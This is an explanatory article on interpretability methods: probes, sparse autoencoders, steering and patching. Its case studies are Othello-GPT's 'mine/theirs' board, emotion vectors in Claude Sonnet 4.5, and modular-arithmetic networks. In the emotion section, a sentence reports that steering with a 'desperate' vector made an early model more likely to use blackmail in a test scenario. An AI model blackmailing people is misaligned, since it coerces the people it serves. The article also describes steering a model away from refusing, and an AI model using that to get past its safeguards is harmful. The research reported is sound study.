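# How Interpretability Researchers Discover That Their Assumed Concepts Are Wrong

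## Concept sets and the tools that test them

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally and how those computations produce its behaviour. Developers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to find that out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two ways to do this. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart and then try to work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with concepts, such as "noun" or "angry customer", and search the network for something that corresponds to them.

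Researchers who begin with concepts need a *concept set*, which lists the concepts, the values each can take and the relations between them. Many researchers call it an *ontology*. A concept set for weather reports might contain temperature (a number), rain (yes or no) and season (one of four values), plus the rule that summer is warmer than winter. A network trained on the same reports may have learned different variables. A *mismatch* is a difference between the concept set a researcher assumes and the variables the network represents and uses. Reverse engineering the network does not remove this problem, because somebody still has to describe the parts, usually in familiar words.

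### Activations as vectors

A neural network processes each input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called its *activations*. A list of numbers like this is called a vector and can be treated as a point in space. For example, (0.2, −1.3, 0.7) is a point in three-dimensional space. At each layer, a large language model computes a vector of thousands of numbers for every word or piece of a word.

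Treating activations as vectors lets researchers look for meaning in directions as well as in single numbers. In the best-known example, from 2013, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" therefore seems to work as a direction for gender. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one test of such analogies and less than 30% on a larger one.

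A *feature* is a unit of a network's representation, and researchers often take it to be a direction in activation space. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several objects called features, which have in common only that they are internal units a researcher can intervene on. Single neurons (the individual numbers in a list of activations) turned out to be poor candidates for features because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to inputs that seem unrelated to a human observer. One proposed explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons.

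### Tools that read activations

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a labelled concept from activations. It is linear if it uses only a weighted sum. For example, a researcher might train a linear probe on film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", using a layer with just two neurons, and get the weights 0.5 and −1. A review with activations (2, −1) then scores 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, and the probe classes it as positive because the score is above zero. The weights also form a vector, so a linear probe that works gives the researcher a candidate direction for the concept.

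A flexible probe can score well by memorising. To rule this out, researchers compare it with a *baseline*, which is the same analysis on random labels or an untrained network, where the claimed structure cannot exist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends the version that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher trains a second probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the first probe's accuracy on the real labels. If the first probe gets 92% and the second gets 88%, the four-point difference is weak evidence that the activations encode the concept.

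A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns, without concept labels, to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary, where each entry has its own direction. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sizes of the active entries, and the penalty pushes most entries to zero. For a sentence about a wet dog, the SAE might switch on two entries out of many thousands and approximate the activation as 3 times direction A plus 1.2 times direction B. The researcher then looks at other texts that switch on entry A, finds that they all concern dogs, and only then names the entry. The method still rests on assumptions, and some of its output reflects the SAE more than the network being studied.

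Researchers use *singular values* to count the dimensions that a set of vectors fills. For example, the vectors (3, 4), (6, 8) and (−3, −4) have two numbers each, but they all lie on one line through the origin, so together they fill one dimension. The first singular value is the square root of the vectors' summed squared lengths along the direction where that sum is largest, here √(25 + 100 + 25), or about 12.2. The second is calculated the same way along a perpendicular direction, and here it is zero because the vectors don't extend in that direction. Real activations contain noise, so researchers count only the values that are clearly larger than the rest. If a concept that should be a single number fills two dimensions, they have reason to re-examine the shape they assumed for it.

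A *spectrum check* examines how a signal spreads over dimensions or frequencies. It counts dimensions rather than features. Under superposition, a hundred features could share ten dimensions, and the singular values would show only the ten dimensions.

### Tools that change activations

In an *intervention*, the researcher changes activations during a run and observes the output. *Steering* is an intervention that adds a vector to the activations. Arditi and colleagues used steering in 2024 to study how chat models refuse requests. They subtracted a model's average activations on requests it answers from its average activations on requests it refuses. The resulting direction can be used to push the model towards or away from refusing.

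In *patching*, the researcher replaces some of a model's activations on one input with activations from another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "the capital of France is". The researcher copies in one component's activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and checks whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". If it does, the component matters for the difference between the two prompts. The test cannot detect information that both prompts share, such as that the answer is a city, so the choice of prompts determines in advance which concepts the experiment can reveal.

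### Three assumptions about features

Many of these tools rest on the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, up from 16 two years earlier. A substantial share of them use the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it. It often bundles three assumptions. Write h for the activation vector, cᵢ for the strength of feature i, and fᵢ for its direction:

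1. Features are one-dimensional: a single number cᵢ describes how strongly feature i is present.
2. A linear projection can read them: cᵢ ≈ fᵢ · h, a weighted sum of the activations.
3. They sum to the whole activation: h = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, with nothing left over.

Researchers disagree about which of these assumptions belong to the hypothesis. According to Sharkey and colleagues, an early definition required features to be one-dimensional, a claim that later work refuted. The refutation relied partly on features that form circles. However, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that circles can also arise when a network compresses and reconstructs one-dimensional features, so a circle alone does not rule them out. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis as a sum of concept vectors. Anyone who adopts that definition also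 adopts the third assumption, perhaps without noticing.

Each assumption can fail while others hold. A compass bearing does not fit on a line, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are neighbours, but a network could store its sine and cosine as two numbers, and a linear projection could read each of them. Linear readability can fail even for a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether two light switches are in the same position. No threshold on a weighted sum of the two positions can decide this, so no linear probe could read the answer from a network that stored only the positions.

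The assumption that an activation is the sum of its features is the easiest to overlook, and it can fail even when the other two hold. Suppose a language model has a thousand animal features, such as "elephant" and "parrot", in a fifty-dimensional part of its activation space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal and each attribute is a single number that a linear projection can read, so the other two assumptions hold. But the activation for an elephant equals the elephant vector, and it also equals the sum of the elephant's fifty attribute values, each multiplied by its axis. Adding up all 1,050 features therefore gives twice the activation.

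Dropping either the animals or the attributes from the list doesn't work either. The part of the model that stores facts about elephants reads the elephant direction, while the part that handles allergies reads furriness. The allergy part has a thousand small connections if the description uses only animals, and the elephant part has fifty if it uses only attributes. Some interpretability researchers object that an elephant in this model is just a bundle of attributes, so the attributes are the real units. The reply is that parts of the model respond to this particular bundle, and they are very hard to recognise in a description that leaves it out. The thought experiment gives no evidence about how often real models are built this way, but it does show that the assumption that an activation is a sum of concept directions needs its own justification. Sparse autoencoders depend on that assumption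 because they rebuild the whole activation from one dictionary.

### Five ways a concept set can be wrong

A concept set can contain the wrong variables. If a librarian has shelved books by height, a visitor who expects them to be shelved by author will see no order.

A concept set can have the right variable in the *wrong shape*. For example, if ten dinner guests are numbered in order around a circular table, guests 1 and 10 are neighbours, but a list from 1 to 10 puts them at opposite ends.

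A concept set can treat *two things as one*. English speakers call both the sky and a navy uniform blue, whereas Russian has separate words for the lighter and the darker colour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that even human languages divide the same range of colours differently.

A concept set can have a *missing concept*. A cook who knows only sweet, sour, salty and bitter cannot say what mushrooms, aged cheese and soy sauce have in common. Researchers can sometimes detect such a gap indirectly. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study cases in which an unobserved concept creates relations between the known concepts that the existing set cannot make consistent. They detected these contradictions in the representations of language and vision models with a similarity measure adapted to the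 task, while ordinary distances between vectors missed them.

Finally, a concept can be readable in the activations but unused, because they can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A researcher can test whether the network uses a concept by removing its direction from the activations and checking whether the output gets worse. Barez and colleagues caution that an unchanged output does not prove the concept was unused, because the network may have a second copy elsewhere.

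### Why the error is hard to see

A probe's score measures how well a formula applied to the activations reproduces the labels. If the labels draw the boundaries between categories in the wrong place, the score may not reveal it. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probing can find only the concepts researchers were already looking for. Pierucci and colleagues extend the point to most methods that start from human labels. These methods are good at sampling the concepts that humans and the network share, but they leave the network's other concepts unexplored.

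A high score is also compatible with several concept sets. Suppose a network reads weather reports and recommends clothing. A researcher believes that it represents the month, and trains a probe on European reports to tell January from July. The probe is right almost every time. But the network represents only temperature, which is enough to tell the two months apart in Europe. The probe would score equally well under either concept set, however many European reports the researcher used. Testing it on Australian reports would reveal the difference, because the seasons are reversed there and the probe would get the months backwards. In a *transfer test* like this one, researchers train a probe on one kind of input and test it on another in which the concept should be the same.

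Low scores are just as hard to interpret, because the information may be absent or may be present in a form that the probe cannot detect. A more powerful probe might detect it, but a flexible enough tool can also make a wrong concept set look right. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can match almost any network to a researcher's preferred model of it, even a network with random weights.

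With methods that don't use labels, the problem arises later, when a person names what the method found. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which annotators looked at the texts that most strongly activated directions in BERT, an early language model. The annotators assigned very different meanings to the same direction depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

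### Does a network have an ontology at all?

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, "ontology" means the objects and categories a mind reasons with. The word suggests that a system first translates its input into categories and then reasons about them. Some alignment researchers doubt that neural networks work this way. They argue that this picture comes from how human thought appears from the inside, and that it predicts little. A network may transform its input gradually, with no layer where categorising stops and reasoning starts. Or there may be many places to draw that line, each giving different categories, so there would be no single ontology to find.

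Barez and colleagues raise a related worry about labels. When researchers call a feature a "borzoi detector", they choose the words and the level of detail, and several descriptions can fit the same causal evidence. Barez and colleagues leave open whether researchers should expect one correct description or accept several.

The best reply is that a concept set only has to predict what happens when somebody intervenes on a network, not explain how the network thinks. In the clothing example, a researcher could give the network a July report from Sydney and change only the value along the probe's direction, replacing it with the value from a July report from Madrid. If that direction encodes the month, the recommendation should not change, since both reports are from July. If it encodes temperature, the recommendation should move from a coat towards a T-shirt. The two concept sets therefore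 predict different recommendations, which the researcher can check. Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers can even locate a representation, manipulate it and measure its effects before anyone can say what it means.

This reply limits researchers to local claims. They cannot distinguish two concept sets that predict the same result for every intervention, and a successful intervention does not rule out other representations of the concept in the network. Lee and colleagues add that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. Researchers may also use the same name for different features. One group studied "gender" as the step from "king" to "queen", another as bias in sentences about nurses, and a result about one need not hold for the other.

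## Othello boards stored as "mine" and "theirs"

Board games are useful for testing probes because a short program can calculate the true position after every move. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its colour, and the trapped discs flip. A disc can therefore change colour many times in a game, sometimes because of a move several squares away.

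In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on move lists from 20 million random legal games. The model has eight layers and represents each move with 512 numbers. Its input was only a list of square names such as E3 and D3, with no board, rules or colours, and it learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. Memorising games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that open with C4, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

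### Black, white or empty

If the model tracks the board, the obvious guess is that it represents each square as black, white or empty, as a spectator would. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict these labels from the activations. Their linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer. The best linear probe on an untrained copy of the model got 26.7% wrong, so training the model had made little difference to the linear probes' accuracy.

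They then tried a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer. Its error rate fell to 1.7% on the trained model but stayed above 25% on the untrained one. The trained model contained information about the board that the linear probes had missed.

To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They picked a disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified the disc as the opposite colour. Then they let the model finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 cases, the model made an average of 0.22 errors, counting missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.23 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach (0.18 errors with the edit, 1.76 without). Edits based on the linear probes left more errors than no edit.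 Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

### How the labels came to change

In March 2023, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported a different answer in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, after about 20 hours of work. Nanda had been suspicious of the nonlinear result because networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which make a weighted sum the easiest thing for a later layer to read. Either Othello-GPT was an exception, or it stored simpler variables linearly and the probe was computing the colours from them. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted a hidden linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had expected a nonlinear one.

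Before trying new labels, Nanda took the first 30 moves of one game and changed only the last, which made square C0 (he numbers columns from zero) illegal instead of legal. He then patched individual neurons from the original run into the altered one. Patching a single neuron in layer 5 recovered 75% of the difference in the model's score for C0.

To find out what this neuron responded to, Nanda collected the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, where it was most active. Within a game, the neuron was active on every other move, on black's turns in some games and white's in others. Some of the positions had a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2, and others had the reverse. When Nanda swapped the colours on alternate turns, D1 always held a disc of the opponent and E2 a disc of the player about to move. C0, D1 and E2 lie on one diagonal, so this arrangement makes C0 a legal move if it is empty.

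Nanda had seen an earlier clue but missed its meaning. Some of the model's attention heads, which copy information from one position in a sequence to another, attended only to every second move.

At this point Nanda wrote in his notes that linear probes might be failing because the game is turn-based. Relabelling the boards seemed like too much coding, so he kept the labels "black" and "white" and trained one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's. Both were nearly perfect. Each also worked on the other player's turns once he swapped its "black" and "white" answers, though less well in the corners, and the two probes' directions were almost exact opposites. If a probe fails a transfer test like this one by being wrong in a consistent way, it has found a real variable, and the errors show how to correct the label.

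### Results under both labellings

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained. They trained a single linear probe on all turns, labelling each square "mine" (held by the player about to move), "yours" or "empty".

| Study | Probe | Labels | Lowest error rate at any layer |
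|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

With the new labels, the simpler probe did better than the nonlinear one had with the old labels. Editing also became simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the mover's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for the step-by-step method and 2.72 with no edit. Nanda's original post had weaker evidence, because it used only a few individual games and the strength of the edit sometimes needed tuning.

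The result also holds for models that other researchers trained from scratch. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that linear probes on their eight-layer model reached at most 75.8% accuracy when pieces were labeled "black" and "white", but 99.5% when they were labeled "mine" and "yours". In the model's first four layers, nearly all the attention heads they could classify attended to either the mover's past moves or the opponent's.

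### Why colour defeats a linear probe

A short calculation shows why the linear probes failed. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. If +1 stands for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is m·t.

| Owner m | Turn t | Colour m·t |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (mine) | +1 (black to move) | +1 (black) |
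| +1 (mine) | −1 (white to move) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (theirs) | +1 (black to move) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (theirs) | −1 (white to move) | +1 (black) |

Suppose a linear probe could read the colour from m and t. It would calculate a score a·m + b·t + k, with the weights chosen so that the score is positive for black and negative for white. The two black rows require

a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0.

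Adding these gives 2k > 0, so k must be positive. The two white rows require

a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0.

Adding these gives 2k < 0, so k must be negative. No number is both, so no such probe exists. This is the same problem as the two light switches, with "black" in place of "same position".

A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units to compute the colour. One computes m + t and replaces negative results with zero, and the other does the same with −m − t. Their sum is the absolute value |m + t|, which is 2 when owner and turn have the same sign and 0 when they differ. Subtracting 1 gives the colour in all four rows. Nanda guessed that Li's nonlinear probe had learned something like this.

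The same algebra explains the probes that Nanda trained on one player's turns. On black's turns t is always +1, so the colour equals m and a linear probe can read it. On white's turns the colour equals −m, so the probe finds the same direction with its sign reversed. A probe trained on both players' turns has to fit two opposite directions, which cancel.

It also explains why Li and colleagues could edit the board successfully with the wrong labels. The turn is fixed in any one position, so changing a disc's colour also changes its owner. Their edits showed that the model used a representation of the board, but not whether it encoded colour or ownership. To tell these apart, a researcher has to push along one fixed direction on both players' turns. The square should become black each time if the direction encodes colour, but black on black's turns and white on white's if it encodes ownership.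 Nanda and colleagues came closer to this test because they used the same "mine" direction regardless of whose turn it was.

### When a gap between probes is a useful signal

When a linear probe fails on a concept but a small nonlinear probe succeeds, the model may represent a simple variable that the researcher has mislabeled. The researcher can check this by looking for a second variable that changes what the label means, such as whose turn it is in Othello. If a linear probe works when that variable is held fixed, and the probe's direction changes when the variable does, the labels probably need to change. Truth probes show a similar sign flip on some negated sentences.

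However, the gap alone does not reveal the right label. Nanda got the idea of "mine" from studying a neuron, not from the labels "black", "white" and "empty". The gap can also have other causes. A powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and calculate the board itself, so its success would not show that the model had computed the board. The best evidence against this in Li's experiment is that the nonlinear probe did poorly on the untrained copy, which also preserves some information about the moves. A network might also store a concept nonlinearly, since its later layers are nonlinear and could decode it, and then no new label would close the gap.

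The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because wrong labels do not always produce a gap. If Li and colleagues had tested only positions with black to move, a linear probe for colour would have been almost perfect, and nobody would have had a reason to change the labels. The gap appeared because their data included both players' turns.

A linear probe that gets 75% to 80% of squares right is no evidence that the model represents colour, because a classifier can reach similar accuracy without the model. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested a classifier that was given which player had placed each disc but did not calculate which discs had flipped. It reached 80% accuracy, while the linear probe for black and white reached only 74% in Garg's replication.

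Garg also calculated how much of the gap between this floor and a perfect score each probe closed. The linear probe for mine and theirs reached 99% accuracy, closing 92% of the gap above its own floor of 81%. A nonlinear probe for colour closed only 45%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. The earlier studies reported 98%, so Garg's lower figure probably reflects how the probes were built as well as what the model contains.

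### What later work adds

A linear probe can find the board in a model that doesn't use it. Hazineh and colleagues trained a single-layer Othello model and could read "mine" and "theirs" from it about as well as from the first layer of their larger models. But when they edited this representation, the predicted moves did not change accordingly. In the eight-layer model, edits worked in the middle layers but had no effect in the last two, where the probe was close to its most accurate. The model had presumably finished using the board by then, though the probe could still read it.

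The board also doesn't account for everything Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, which shouldn't happen if the model always works out the board first. They suggest that the model has shortcuts for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Edits to the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so the model seems to use the shortcuts alongside the board.

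Nanda had suspected that the model might hold several copies of the board, because training randomly switched off parts of the network, which favors redundancy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests this for one layer. A linear probe read the board from that layer with 99.4% accuracy. After the first probe's directions were removed from the activations, a newly trained probe reached 33%, which is no better than guessing among three labels. So the layer held no second linear copy, although a linear probe could not have detected a nonlinear one.

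Some researchers doubt that probes are the right evidence. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) studies seven families of language model, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Instead of training probes on labelled squares, the study aligned the models' representations with the board without supervision, and matched up to 99% of positions correctly. This makes it less likely that only probes can find the board. But the result concerns where the squares are, not what is on them, so it doesn't show whether the models store pieces by colour or by ownership. Finding a board inside a model also doesn't show that the model will rely on it when learning a new task, which researchers study separately as the model's inductive bias.

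The newest qualification comes from two of the researchers behind the relabelling. A linear probe for Othello uses 192 directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares, and treats "mine on D1" and "mine on D2" as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions share parts. Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each label. It also learns to convert the activations into a table of numbers B, which records what is on every square. The score for a label on a square is then

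score = rᵀ B f.

Suppose that the square vectors all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and that the same is true of the label vectors. If B is the sum of r fᵀ over the squares, with the correct label vector for each square, the score is 1 for every correct pairing and 0 for every other pairing. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg used fewer dimensions than this requires, so their vectors overlapped somewhat.

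Their probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. Linear probes compressed to the same size by an ordinary method reached only 85%, so the saving depends on separating squares from labels. The learned square vectors also reflected the shape of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its real neighbours on the board, well above the figure for the same kind of probe trained on artificial activations. Edits based on the new probe brought the errors close to zero.

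"Mine" and "theirs" may therefore be the right labels but an incomplete set of concepts, because a list of 192 separate directions leaves out how those directions relate to each other. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg do not claim that the model stores squares and labels separately. They had to choose the structure before they could look for it, just as Li and colleagues had to choose their labels.

### Emotions of the present speaker

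Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate". They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave one vector per emotion.

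Researchers studying a chat would naturally assume one emotional state for the user and another for the Assistant, the character the model plays. The first measurements fit this assumption. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which the user's mood differed from the mood they expected in the reply, such as one from a cheerful user who has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Emotion readings at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with those just before the reply (r = 0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted its emotional content better (r = 0.87) than those from the user's message did (r = 0.59).

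These measurements have two explanations. The model could represent the user's emotions and the Assistant's separately, or it could have one representation for the emotions of whoever is speaking. Measuring each character only on its own turn can't distinguish these explanations, because the character being measured is always the speaker.

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore had a model write dialogues in which each character's emotion was chosen at random, for example an excited human and a melancholy assistant. They then extracted vectors for each character's emotion on each character's turns, which gave four sets of vectors.

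| | On the user's turn | On the Assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| User's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The similar vectors lay on the diagonals, not within each row as they would if the model organised emotions by character. Vectors for the user's emotions on the user's turn had nearly the same directions as those for the Assistant's emotions on the Assistant's turn, and the two "other speaker" sets also matched each other. Vectors for the present speaker and the other speaker were almost perpendicular, even when they came from the same words. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes such representations as "relationally indexed".

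Sofroniew and colleagues also checked whether the pattern depended on the model's role as an assistant. They replaced the names with "Person 1" and "Person 2", and in one version presented the dialogue as a story the Assistant was telling. The vectors hardly changed, and the researchers found no significant representation specific to the user or the Assistant in these probes.

The structure resembles Othello's, with the user and the Assistant in place of black and white, but here the two directions are perpendicular, not opposite. A linear probe for "the user is angry", trained on all turns, would still have difficulty, because it would have to read one direction on the user's turns and another on the Assistant's, and each direction describes the wrong character half the time. Sofroniew and colleagues discovered this structure without needing a probe to fail, because they had varied character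 and turn independently and could compare the directions.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a representation of a character's emotional state that persists even when the emotion isn't relevant to the current words. They trained a linear classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed their emotions, hid them or talked about something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers note that the model might still store the state nonlinearly, or might retrieve the emotion from earlier text when needed.

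The evidence that the model uses these representations is stronger for the present speaker than for the other one. Steering with the "desperate" vector made an early version of the model more likely to use blackmail in a test scenario, and steering with the "calm" vector made it less likely. Those vectors came from the original stories and resemble the present-speaker vectors much more than the other-speaker ones.

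## Modular arithmetic and the frequency spectrum

Adding modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 = 3, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. Interpretability researchers like this task because small networks can learn it perfectly and every possible input can be tested.

Networks trained on addition modulo p arrange numbers in a different shape from the obvious one, a line from small to large. With a line, a network would add two sizes and subtract p if the result was p or more. Researchers discovered the different shape from the frequencies in the *embedding*, the list of values that a network learns for each possible input.

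### Finding a wave in an irregular list

Suppose a network adds modulo 11, and one coordinate of its embedding has these values for the numbers 0 to 10:

0.64, 0.16, −0.85, 0.95, −0.40, −0.43, 0.96, −0.83, 0.13, 0.67, −1.00

The list looks like noise. A *discrete Fourier transform* compares it with waves of different frequencies. For each frequency k, it multiplies the value for each number t by cos(2πkt/11) and adds up the products to get C. It does the same with sin(2πkt/11) to get S. The magnitude √(C² + S²) is large if the list contains a wave that completes k cycles over the 11 numbers. Frequencies above 5 add no information, because at whole numbers a wave of frequency 11 − k is indistinguishable from one of frequency k.

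| Frequency | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 |

The list is a pure wave of frequency 4. It looks irregular because the wave moves through more than a third of a cycle from each number to the next. Reading every third value instead (0, 3, 6, 9, then 1, because 12 counts as 1) makes the wave visible:

0.64, 0.95, 0.96, 0.67, 0.16, −0.40, −0.83, −1.00, −0.85, −0.43, 0.13

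If a second coordinate contains the same wave shifted by a quarter cycle, the two coordinates place the 11 numbers on a circle.

### Five frequencies out of 56

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised these pairs and failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer the unseen pairs almost perfectly, a delayed jump known as *grokking*.

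A Fourier transform of the embedding showed only six clear peaks among 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues used these peaks and the network's weights to work out an algorithm, which uses w = 2πk/113 for each frequency k.

1. The embedding converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, for example cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
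3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. The network adds up the scores from all five frequencies.

The last step matters because a single frequency barely separates some answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total falls well below the correct answer's.

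Nanda and colleagues tested this account with *ablations*, which delete part of a computation. They measured the effect on the network's *loss*, which is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while deleting all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variance in the output scores. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, each used three or four frequencies, which varied between networks.

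The same check works in other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. Language models also store numbers partly as periodic features.

### Multiplication and the choice of transform

The Fourier transform above assumes that the inputs are ordered 0, 1, 2 and so on. This order suits addition, because adding 1 always moves one step along it. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but the spectra of those networks looked different. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) introduced a measure of how many frequencies stand out. This measure tracked learning well for addition, but for multiplication a better indicator was whether the components were mostly sines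 or mostly cosines. Other researchers had derived a solution for multiplication that needs every frequency, so the network's algorithm seemed less interpretable than the one for addition.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the crowded spectrum came from using the wrong transform. Modulo 11, the first ten powers of 2, starting from 2⁰, are 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6, which include every number from 1 to 10. Since 8 is 2³ and 5 is 2⁴, their product is 2⁷, which is 7, the remainder when 40 is divided by 11. Multiplying numbers therefore means adding their exponents, so a network that stores each number by its exponent can reuse the method for addition.

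Suppose one coordinate of an embedding is a single wave over the exponents, cos(2π · exponent/10). Its spectrum depends on the order in which the researcher lists the numbers:

| Magnitude at frequency | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in order of size | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Numbers in order of exponent | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the numbers are arranged in order of size, this wave also consists entirely of sines, because its value at 11 − x is the negative of its value at x. Any single-frequency wave over the exponents gives either only sines or only cosines, which may explain the pattern found in 2024.

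*The Discrete-Log Clock* found a sparse embedding and neurons that group cleanly by frequency when it used the transform that suits multiplication. A crowded spectrum is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a simple variable. The tool may have failed because the researcher described the inputs in the wrong terms, as with the linear probes in Othello.

### Two algorithms behind one spectrum

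A sparse spectrum can also mislead, because different computations can start from the same circles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which let it multiply values from its two inputs. The other had constant attention, so it could only add them. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first used the algorithm described by Nanda and colleagues and the second used a different one. They named the first algorithm the *Clock* and the second the *Pizza*.

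The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose angle is half the summed angle, so the network still has to double it. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and absolute values are easy for a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero. The two algorithms give each possible answer c these scores:

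- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a 12-hour clock face with frequency 1, these four sums all equal 8:

| Sum | Clock score for 8 | Pizza score for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

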